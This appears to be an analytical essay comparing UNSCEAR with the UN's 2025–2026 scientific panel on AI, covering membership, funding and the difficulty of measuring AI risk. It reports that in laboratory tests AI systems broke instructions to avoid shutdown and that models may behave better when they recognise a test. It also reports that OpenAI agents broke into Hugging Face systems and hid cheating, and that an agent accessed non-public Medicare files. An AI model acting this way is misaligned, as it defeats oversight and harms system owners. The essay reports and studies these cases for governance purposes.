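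That year the secretariat gained a second professional post, at a middle grade, but this did not solve the problem for long. The secretary resigned in January 2017, and UNEP failed to find a successor in two rounds of recruitment. The Committee had to postpone another session. The Committee asked the UN's internal oversight office to investigate the recruitment and to consider whether UNEP was the right host. Upgrading one post to give the secretary a proper deputy would have cost $24,900 a year. The UN General Assembly's budget advisers recommended against it in December 2018, saying the matter should wait until the new secretary was in place.

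The Committee has filled some of the gap with voluntary contributions to a trust fund set up by UNEP and with staff lent by member states. In 2021 the Secretary-General told the UN General Assembly that the secretariat still depended heavily on both. Australia had warned in 2007 that the fund should not replace a proper budget. The warning was sensible, because a body that assesses reactor accidents is easier to accuse of bias when states with reactors help fund it, as the Committee found after accepting Japanese money for its work on Fukushima. It is unclear how hard the UN's wider spending cuts of 2025 and 2026 will hit the Committee, but its secretariat has only five people.

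### From fifteen members to 31

| Decision | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | The founding members | 15 |
| 1973 | West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan | 20 |
| 1986 | China | 21 |
| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 |
| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 |

The 1973 resolution added seats and also allowed the Committee to send a team of its experts to any country that believed nuclear tests were exposing it to radiation, if that country asked and paid. Fallout from tests was still a concern because France and China had not signed the 1963 treaty.

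The longest dispute was over the six states that applied to join in 2007. Pakistan complained that the Committee's first members had made up nearly 20 per cent of the UN's member states, according to the United Nations' *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk* (2010). By 2010 the 21 members made up about 11 per cent. Belarus and Ukraine had a stronger claim, since they had suffered the worst of Chernobyl and were still not members when the Committee completed its 2008 report on the accident. They could send observers, but Ukraine said observer status made it harder to get documents and kept it out of decisions.

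The Committee works by consensus, and existing members worried that a larger group would find it harder to agree. In 2010 the Committee described 21 members as an appropriate size. Delegates discussed ways to make room for new members without increasing the total, such as having neighbouring countries share a delegation or letting inactive members leave. India refused to share its seat. Belarus remarked that one member had contributed nothing, which counted against any scientific defence of the existing list.

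States also argued about money. Japan and Australia wanted the finances settled before the Committee admitted anyone, while Cuba wanted it to consider the applicants as soon as possible. The sums were small. In one debate reported by the United Nations, a speaker put the cost of enlargement at $90,000 over two years, or $7,500 a year for each applicant if that covered all six. In 2011 the Assembly admitted them on the understanding that the existing budget would cover the increase. Cost was a real concern for an office with one scientist, but citing it was also a more polite way to justify delay than saying that a particular country would be unhelpful.

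In 2018 the Assembly adopted a procedure for admitting new members that still ties growth to funding. Every ten years the Secretary-General passes on a list of interested states, which then attend as observers until the Assembly decides on their membership in the fourth year. Further growth must wait for a full review of the finances and a stronger secretariat. The next list is due in 2027.

A US amendment to the 2018 resolution lost by 17 votes to 7, with 114 abstentions. The United States and Israel then voted against the clause that lets the UN General Assembly promote observers to members, while 136 states voted to keep it. The two may have objected because Iran was one of the four observers waiting for a seat. All four joined after the Assembly adopted its December 2021 resolution without a vote.

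Enlargement does not appear to have damaged the Committee's work. All 27 members attended the 2018 session, and the Committee produced more reports in the decade after 2011 than in the decade before, though it also had more staff. Its best-known internal dispute since enlargement, over the Fukushima draft, began with Belgium, a founding member.

### The case for a low profile

Yasuhito Sasaki, who chaired the Committee in 2006, recalled that governments had once been very hesitant to talk about radiation, and that the Committee's meetings were one place where they exchanged information. Because the meetings were closed, delegates had little to gain from making speeches for the newspapers.

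Public debates on UNSCEAR's work can attract political accusations. In the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, Syria used these debates in both 2006 and 2009 to accuse Israel of dumping nuclear waste in the occupied Golan. The comparison with UNSCEAR's own meetings is imperfect, because Syria had no seat on UNSCEAR and the speakers in the Fourth Committee are diplomats. But if UNSCEAR had met in public, its scientists might well have received instructions to answer such charges.

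Delegates also had time to get to know one another. While UNSCEAR prepared its 1977 report, Jaworowski was its rapporteur, the officer responsible for the Committee's record. He still represented Poland 25 years later. Gentner ran the secretariat in 2002 and chaired the Committee by 2009. The 1977 report's list of officers also shows how routine contact across the blocs had become. A Belgian chaired two of the sessions, with a Czechoslovak deputy and Jaworowski as rapporteur. The Czechoslovak chaired the last session, with a West German deputy and an Indian rapporteur. People who expect to meet again next year have a reason to keep their arguments civil, though none of this proves that the scientists agreed.

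A body that gets little publicity also has fewer widely reported conclusions to defend. UNSCEAR never published a total death toll for Chernobyl, so it has never had to revise one.

The main weakness in this argument is that obscurity cannot explain how the Committee gained its authority, though it may have helped the Committee keep it. The Committee became obscure only after it had built its reputation with the reports of 1958 and 1962, when fallout was front-page news and its delegates were voting on whether to call for an end to nuclear tests.

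### Sessions since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put two UNSCEAR members at war, but the committee has continued to hold annual sessions and approve reports. According to EnPress Publisher's *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2024), the Fourth Committee approved the yearly resolution on UNSCEAR without a vote in October 2024, and speakers called for the scientific work to stay apolitical.

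The war could partly explain why Ukraine sent so few people to the sessions from 2019 to 2024, but that period begins three years before the invasion, so the count does not show how much of the low attendance is due to the war. The sessions are closed, and the published reports would not reveal tension between delegations. The Committee has still agreed on its reports during the war, but these have dealt with subjects such as medical scans and natural radiation, on which Russia and Ukraine have little reason to disagree. Agreeing on an assessment of damage to a Ukrainian nuclear plant would be much harder.

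### What obscurity cost

The Committee's delays did the most harm after Chernobyl. Crick admitted in 2007 that its update might have cleared up some questions if it had been ready for the twentieth anniversary in April 2006. Instead the public heard competing death tolls from the Chernobyl Forum and its critics. The Committee could have explained why those tolls differed while people were still interested, though it would not have offered one of its own.

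UNSCEAR's Chernobyl report came out in February 2011, two months before the disaster's 25th anniversary and a few weeks before the accident at Fukushima. By then few people outside the profession knew to consult the committee. In 2007 and 2008 its secretariat had answered a little over 100 enquiries from journalists, scientists and the public, or about one a week. A booklet for general readers came out in 1985 and was revised in the early 1990s, but not again until 2016. People in Japan who wanted a plain explanation of a millisievert in March 2011 were more likely to get it from television, the plant's owner or a campaign group than from UNSCEAR.

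The Committee's obscurity probably also made its budget easier to cut. Radiation specialists and a few delegations complained, but few voters would have cared about a shortfall of several hundred thousand dollars in a Vienna office. Joyce Lipsztein, the Brazilian who chaired the Committee in 2002, compared leaving it without funds to "not buying insurance". The case for more money became easier to make after Fukushima.

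The lack of publicity seems to have mattered less for data collection, since national regulators knew about the Committee anyway. In the 1980s, 14 countries supplied figures on workers' doses. By the 2000s, when the secretariat had only one scientist, 52 did. The number rose only to 57 in the following decade, despite a new online system and much more attention to radiation.

### Choice or lack of means

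The Committee's privacy is partly its own choice. Delegates meet in closed sessions, avoid recommending policy, and have declined to project deaths from very small doses. Many also wanted to keep the membership small.

UNSCEAR did not choose to be late or little known. In 2010 it called the late publication of its annexes "intolerable" and told the secretariat to publish the Chernobyl material well before the accident's anniversary. The secretariat blamed the delays partly on too few staff and unreliable funding. The United Nations reported that Crick had told the Fourth Committee in 2006 that UNSCEAR should better explain its findings to delegates and the public. These statements suggest that the people involved did not value obscurity as a way of protecting the science.

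The Committee had a second professional after 2010, and after Fukushima it also had donations and borrowed staff. It used this help to publish more often, rewrite the booklet, make it available in twelve languages and send its scientists to answer questions in Japan. The accident also increased demand for its work, so the extra help was not the only cause of these changes. But the Committee's sessions stayed closed throughout, which suggests that delegates could have kept the privacy they valued and still published on time.

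## The United Nations AI panel of 2025–2026

In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of experts advising the Secretary-General, recommended an international scientific panel on AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, named two precedents, UNSCEAR and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

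The panel it recommended was nevertheless quite unlike UNSCEAR. Its members would serve as individuals, not in government delegations. They would report every year and issue extra reports when new risks emerged. The Advisory Body also hoped the UN could offer researchers a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas across countries and companies that might not otherwise deal with each other. UNSCEAR provided something like that during the Cold War, but its scientists met there as representatives of their states.

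### Forty experts without delegations

The General Assembly mostly followed this advice. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel, or "the Panel"). Its forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must issue an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, where the Panel presents its report.

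An open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended forty people for the General Assembly to appoint. He had to give "due consideration" to government nominees but did not have to choose them. On UNSCEAR, by contrast, each member government chooses its own representative.

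The Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and required candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. The forty members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, while Russia, India, Iran and Israel have one each. The United States and China, which have the most at stake because their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, together hold a tenth of the seats. In 1955 the three states that had tested nuclear weapons held a fifth of the seats on UNSCEAR.

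Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which a government might influence the work. In 1955 the United States had taken nearly the opposite position, insisting that UNSCEAR was a body of governments. Keeping technology companies from influencing the Panel was much less controversial.

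The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules either, so the resolution does not specify how members should draft, review or approve a report. The Panel has to write these rules itself, whereas in the IPCC a plenary of all member states decides them.

The resolution also excludes military AI from the Panel's work. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the resolution itself as focused on non-military AI. In the United Nations draft of 17 July, negotiators extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. Governments created UNSCEAR, by contrast, because of weapons tests. Leaving out military AI probably made the resolution easier for rival powers to accept, but it also means that the Panel cannot assess the uses of AI on which those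 powers are least likely to believe each other.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. But at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the forty nominees. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member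 scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its core missions, such as peace and human rights, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no regulatory power, so her objection applies more to what the UN might later do with the findings than to the Panel itself.

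Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated. Ukraine's delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

The vote illustrates an advantage of appointing individuals. If the Panel had consisted of national delegations, the United States, which has most of the known computing power for AI, could have refused to send one, leaving the Panel without any American members. Instead, two Americans joined over their government's objection.

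The disadvantage is that their agreement does not commit the US government. An American delegation approved UNSCEAR's 1958 report, but the US government opposed the appointment of the Panel's forty members and can easily dismiss the findings as their personal opinions.

### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner. The first Global Dialogue was due in Geneva in early July, which left about four months to write a report. Members met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online.

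On 1 July the Panel published a preliminary report instead of the annual report the UN had expected by then. In the press release, the Panel promised its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete had doubled every four to seven months. The Panel also explains that such scores can mislead, because a model may have memorized published answers or may recognize that it is being tested.

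The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will obey their instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

It also covered benefits. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, which saved thousands from blindness because clinics were already in place to treat them. The Panel warned that such gains will be uneven. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, the United States has 75 per cent, China has 15 per cent and the rest of the world has 10 per cent.

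Part of the Panel's job is to document scientific disagreement, and it reported conflicting results on employment. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel took this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the gap could also come from differences in whom the researchers studied.

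The Panel did not estimate how likely the worst outcomes are or how many people they might harm. In 1958, UNSCEAR's experts estimated leukaemia cases using an uncertain figure for the risk per unit of dose, but AI researchers have no accepted equivalent.

The Panel mostly kept to its mandate on policy, though it described a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. This advice is mild, but the American complaint about overreach is easier to repeat when a UN panel suggests a larger role for the UN.

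Guterres welcomed the report and told governments not to wait, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the experts for agreeing on so much so quickly, and described the result as a template for the Geneva meeting, which more than 30 panel members were due to attend on 6 and 7 July. Guterres had recommended the panel's members, so his praise was predictable. The Chinese response is more informative, but a harder test would be whether a major government accepts a finding it dislikes.

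### The first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026 the Panel released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some agents hid attempts to cheat in the evaluation, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

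In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

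The Panel finished this work within months, though it published an advance, unedited version. UNSCEAR was far slower after Chernobyl, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Cancers take years to appear, whereas investigators of the Hugging Face incident could examine the agents' messages soon afterwards.

Guterres backed the brief the same day. He also welcomed a declaration by 22 countries that AI must remain under human direction. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked states to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Because he chose the list of members and is now campaigning for new institutions, opponents can more easily portray the Panel as part of the campaign, even though it does not control how he uses its findings.

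The Panel's funding has also raised questions. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. This is one outlet's claim. The Panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but the list cannot show whether any of them influenced the text.

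Like UNSCEAR, the Panel will find it hard to avoid donations, because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). They must consult governments on common priorities for AI governance, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends using the Panel's work to guide those consultations. At a review in the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel should continue.

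### Differences from UNSCEAR

| | UNSCEAR | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Each of 31 member states appoints a scientist | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them |
| Instructions from governments | No rule against them in the founding resolution | Members promise not to seek or accept any |
| Approval of the text | Delegations approve it in session | Members reach a broad consensus, and the UN does not review the findings |
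| Mandate | Radiation from all sources, including weapons | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Pace | 27 months from first session to first report | 4 months from first meeting to preliminary report |
| Data | Governments send measurements, and experts add published studies | Existing research, with no power to demand data |

The promise not to take instructions is a safeguard that UNSCEAR's founders did not provide, but it does not change who pays a member's salary. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The Panel lacks the rival delegations that UNSCEAR relies on to catch a biased draft and has to rely on its other members instead, so it matters a good deal how they handle disagreements.

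Britain's delegate raised this point on the day of the appointments. He urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The Panel states in its preliminary report that the text reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell whether forty members supported a particular sentence or twenty-five did. The Panel could name the members who dissent, much as UNSCEAR recorded votes in its 1958 footnotes.

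The secretariat is another possible source of influence. According to Oweke, member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, and preferred to draw on several agencies with experience in AI. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The Panel says its editing staff answer to the members on content. This is sensible, but the forty members are part-time experts who mostly meet online, so they will depend heavily on whoever organizes the drafts.

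The Panel's speed also has a drawback. The IPCC takes six or seven years over an assessment, partly because governments and outside experts review successive drafts. Oweke notes that the Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. An error in a brief could seriously harm a new body that relies mainly on its reputation. However, a careful account of the Hugging Face incident would be of little use if it were not published until 2032.

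### Other ways to involve governments

A different model already existed when the UN created its Panel. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states, each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content.

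This arrangement gives governments a formal role in the process without a veto. But participation is narrow, with fewer than one in six UN member states nominating anyone. Governments can also disown the result, since their representatives only advise.

Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and also co-chairs the UN Panel, an overlap like the one between UNSCEAR and the ICRP. The Panel cites the report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the difficulty of checking companies' safety claims. So when the two agree, their findings are not independent. The Panel's agreement still adds some support, because its members come from many countries that had no part in the earlier report.

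The case for appointing independent individuals is strongest when a government wants to hide something. A panel of individuals could have discussed Zhores Medvedev's account of the Mayak explosion without the consent of a Soviet delegation. But in the 1950s it would probably have received far fewer fallout measurements, because an independent panel has more difficulty obtaining evidence that only governments have.

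The UN has tried the same model on a military subject. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a panel of 21 independent experts on the effects of nuclear war, although France, Russia and Britain voted against it. So such a panel need not exclude military topics. The experts can use published research to study fires, climate and food supplies, but the three governments that opposed the panel have little reason to give it information about their own weapons.

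Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed dividing the assessment of AI between two bodies, with states deeply involved in only one. Governments would have more reason to support that body's conclusions, while the other could report quickly and publish findings that some governments disliked. But there would no longer be a single authoritative account. If the two bodies disagreed about the risk of losing control of AI, each government could cite the answer it preferred.

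A proposal from Oxford would instead put an expert committee beside a council of states. The scientists would keep control of the evidence, and governments would debate policy separately in the council. The difficulty is deciding how much power the council should have over the committee. If the council could only receive reports, governments would be no more committed to the findings than they are now. Letting it choose the questions or approve the summaries would give governments a greater stake in the findings, but also a way to delay or weaken them.

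The Global Dialogue already resembles a weak version of such a council. It hears the Panel's report but does not approve it. The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments could use the Dialogue to ask the Panel a question on which they disagree. A government that had helped write the question would find the answer a little harder to ignore.

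## How evidence about AI differs from evidence about fallout

The UN AI Panel can answer governments' questions only with the evidence its members can get. UNSCEAR's early members argued about policy, but most could collect rain, soil or milk and measure the fallout in it. Five conditions made their work easier, and they hold only partly for AI.

| Condition | Fallout | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
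| Any state can measure the harm on its own territory | Yes for worldwide fallout, no for releases near a closed plant | Yes for effects such as job losses, but a state may miss an intrusion |
| Scientists share a physical unit | Radiation dose | None; the best-known measure is of ability, not harm |
| Member states hold the evidence | Mostly, in government laboratories | Companies hold most of it |
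| Change is slow enough for reports that take years | Strontium-90 stays in soil for decades | Ability at some tasks doubles within months |
| Nobody needs a weapon's design to assess the harm | Samples of soil and food were enough | True of released models, but not of internal or military systems |

### An intrusion that Australia did not notice

On 24 September 2026 Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

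*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the timeline, using documents released in November. The agent got in on 19 June. OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days after that.

The files were on the government's own system, so Australia could in principle have found the intrusion itself, but it didn't. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. By contrast, Japanese doctors in 1954 could see that the crew of the Lucky Dragon were ill without being told by the United States. Scientists can also return to contaminated soil decades later, whereas an intrusion may leave only computer records, which organizations often delete. Australian investigators can examine the portal, but they need OpenAI's cooperation or a legal order to see the company's records of what the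 agent was doing.

Other effects of AI are easier to observe from outside. Any statistics office can track employment among young workers. It then has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, much as UNSCEAR had to separate the effect of radiation from that of screening in the thyroid cancer figures.

It may also be hard to tell whether an intrusion was deliberate, since an AI agent might break into a system by accident while looking up an answer. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under attack. Fallout caused less confusion of this kind because nobody explodes a hydrogen bomb by accident.

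### Hours of human work as a unit

UNSCEAR's delegates could disagree about what 10 mSv did to a person and still agree on how to measure it. The nearest thing to a common unit for AI is the time horizon, which METR, an American non-profit organization that tests AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. They time human experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software and research.
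2. They give a model the same tasks.
3. They fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. They find the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. This is the model's time horizon.

The method works only if the set includes enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But in May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The strongest models now succeed so often that researchers cannot find the task length at which they would fail half the time. A physicist whose radiation counter is overwhelmed can use a less sensitive one, but METR would have to devise many tasks that take an expert several days and then pay experts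 to do them.

The human completion times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. A measured horizon of 16 hours might therefore be about 11 hours after correction, or little more than 6.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. Horizons are fairly similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must read a computer screen, according to METR's list of the method's limitations (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Radiation specialists have agreed weights for combining doses to different organs, but AI researchers have no agreed weights for combining results on programming and visual tasks.

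Even a perfect estimate of a model's time horizon would measure what the model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause. A weaker model with access to a hospital's computers could do more damage than a very capable one behind good safeguards.

In 1958, UNSCEAR's experts were unsure how much harm a given dose did, but they could still produce useful estimates because they could measure strontium-90. An AI panel could also start with measurement. Laboratories in rival countries could run the same tasks on the same model and compare their scores, as fallout laboratories compared their measurements of standard materials. If the scores differed, the panel would know it had a measurement problem to solve before it argued about danger.

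### Access with the company's permission

In the 1950s governments owned all of the bombs and most of the laboratories that measured fallout, whereas today private companies build the leading AI models and keep the records of what those models do.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests some models before their release. In 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and then published a joint report. The institute needs companies to agree to such tests, because no British law obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

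The institute publishes only part of what it finds. When it described its approach in 2024, it said it would keep test details confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and would withhold proprietary information and anything related to national security. That May it released results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell which company had made each model.

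These limits are reasonable, since companies would probably stop cooperating with an institute that revealed their secrets. But a British delegate to an international panel might know that a model was dangerous and be unable to show his colleagues why. British delegates to UNSCEAR had secrets too, but these belonged to their own government, which could release them and eventually released many. A delegate today might need the consent of an American company to release such evidence.

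Brazil's 1955 argument that a committee of countries could draw on each country's resources is therefore weaker for AI. Governments have some evidence of their own, including employment statistics, intelligence on cyberattacks and the records of systems that agents have broken into. They could also require companies to report more. The United States is best placed to do so, but President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

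### Reports that go out of date

Strontium-90 decays so slowly that a good soil measurement from 1958 was still informative ten years later. AI test results go out of date much sooner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace may have quickened since 2024. The UN AI Panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months. The table shows how far the horizon would grow while experts prepared a report.

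| Time taken | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the Panel's preliminary report) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 19 months (UNSCEAR's 2024 report, from approval to publication) | 7 times | 27 times |
| 27 months (UNSCEAR's first report, from first session to completion) | 14 times | 108 times |

If experts tested a model with a one-hour horizon at the start of a 27-month study, the best model at the end would have a horizon of at least 14 hours. The trend may not continue, and it applies mainly to software tasks, but a panel working at UNSCEAR's pace would risk describing models that few people still used.

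Some findings about AI models remain useful longer than test scores do. An explanation of why a model behaves better when it recognizes a test could still be useful several models later. Fallout also changed when atmospheric testing resumed, but UNSCEAR could reuse much the same methods with new measurements. An AI panel could likewise spend longer on its methods and publish new scores every few months.

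### Weapon designs and military promises

UNSCEAR's scientists did not need to know how a bomb worked to estimate how much strontium-90 it had left in the soil. Researchers can likewise test a released model without knowing how its developer trained it.

This is less useful for judging how a company's agents will behave in practice, because that depends on the instructions, tools and permissions the company gives them, which are part of the design. Publishing the evidence can also be dangerous. A detailed account of how to get a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone make one, whereas estimates of leukaemia from fallout didn't help anyone build a bomb. For the worst risks, other states might have to trust a summary rather than see the evidence itself.

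Military systems are the hardest to assess. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, he says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

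Outsiders could not check whether a country was keeping a promise not to let software launch its missiles. Foreign scientists could detect a bomb test from dust in the air, but a missile launched by software looks the same as one launched by an officer. An inspector would need to see the software and the rules of command, which no army is likely to show a rival.

A person's formal approval might not mean much either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

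### What scientists in any country can test

However, scientists in any country can test the models that companies release. Open-weight models are the best for this, since their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that these models were about four months behind the leading closed ones.

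Open-weight models are in one respect better evidence than fallout. Two soil samples from the same field could give different results, but laboratories in Brazil, India and Russia can download identical copies of a model. The developer cannot refuse them access, watch their tests or change the model halfway through. Researchers can also remove a model's safeguards to find out what it would do for a criminal who had done the same. They can often pay to use closed models as well, but on terms the company sets.

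A panel could also use open-weight models to estimate roughly what closed ones can do. If open models lag by four months and time horizons double every four to seven months, the best closed models have horizons 1.5 to 2 times as long as the best open ones. In 1958, UNSCEAR worked with figures for average strontium-90 deposits that differed by more than that. The four-month lag is an average, though, and could be much longer for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software.

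Scientists could use open-weight models to examine claims that rival governments make about each other. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. If any of those models are open-weight, researchers from both countries could measure how much they help an attacker. Showing that someone had used them in an attack would still require evidence from the victims.

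The same limit applies to the Medicare case. Tests on an open-weight model might have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but Australia could not have learned from them that an agent had done so on its portal in June. Epoch's comparison also leaves out models that companies still use only internally, so the gap between what outsiders can download and what the leading companies have is longer than four months by an unknown amount, and military systems may differ from both.

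This evidence also depends on companies continuing to publish their model weights. A developer can withhold the weights of its next model if it considers the model too dangerous or too valuable to release. The testing powers had no such choice with worldwide fallout, which came down on other countries.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have begun arranging to privately exchange some of the information that outsiders cannot get. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. UNSCEAR's founders avoided this mismatch by having every government appoint a scientist.

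The two governments tried again in September 2026, this time during trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

Xi then visited Washington. As a result, according to *Urgent* (2026) from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced much the same but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

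The announcements did not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides first had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and the consequences of failing to report one.

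Details like these could decide whether the channel is useful. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met a 30-day deadline counted from 12 August, when it had a record of the intrusion, but would have missed one counted from the day of the intrusion by more than seven weeks. Either way, Australia would not have heard through this channel, which connects only Washington and Beijing.

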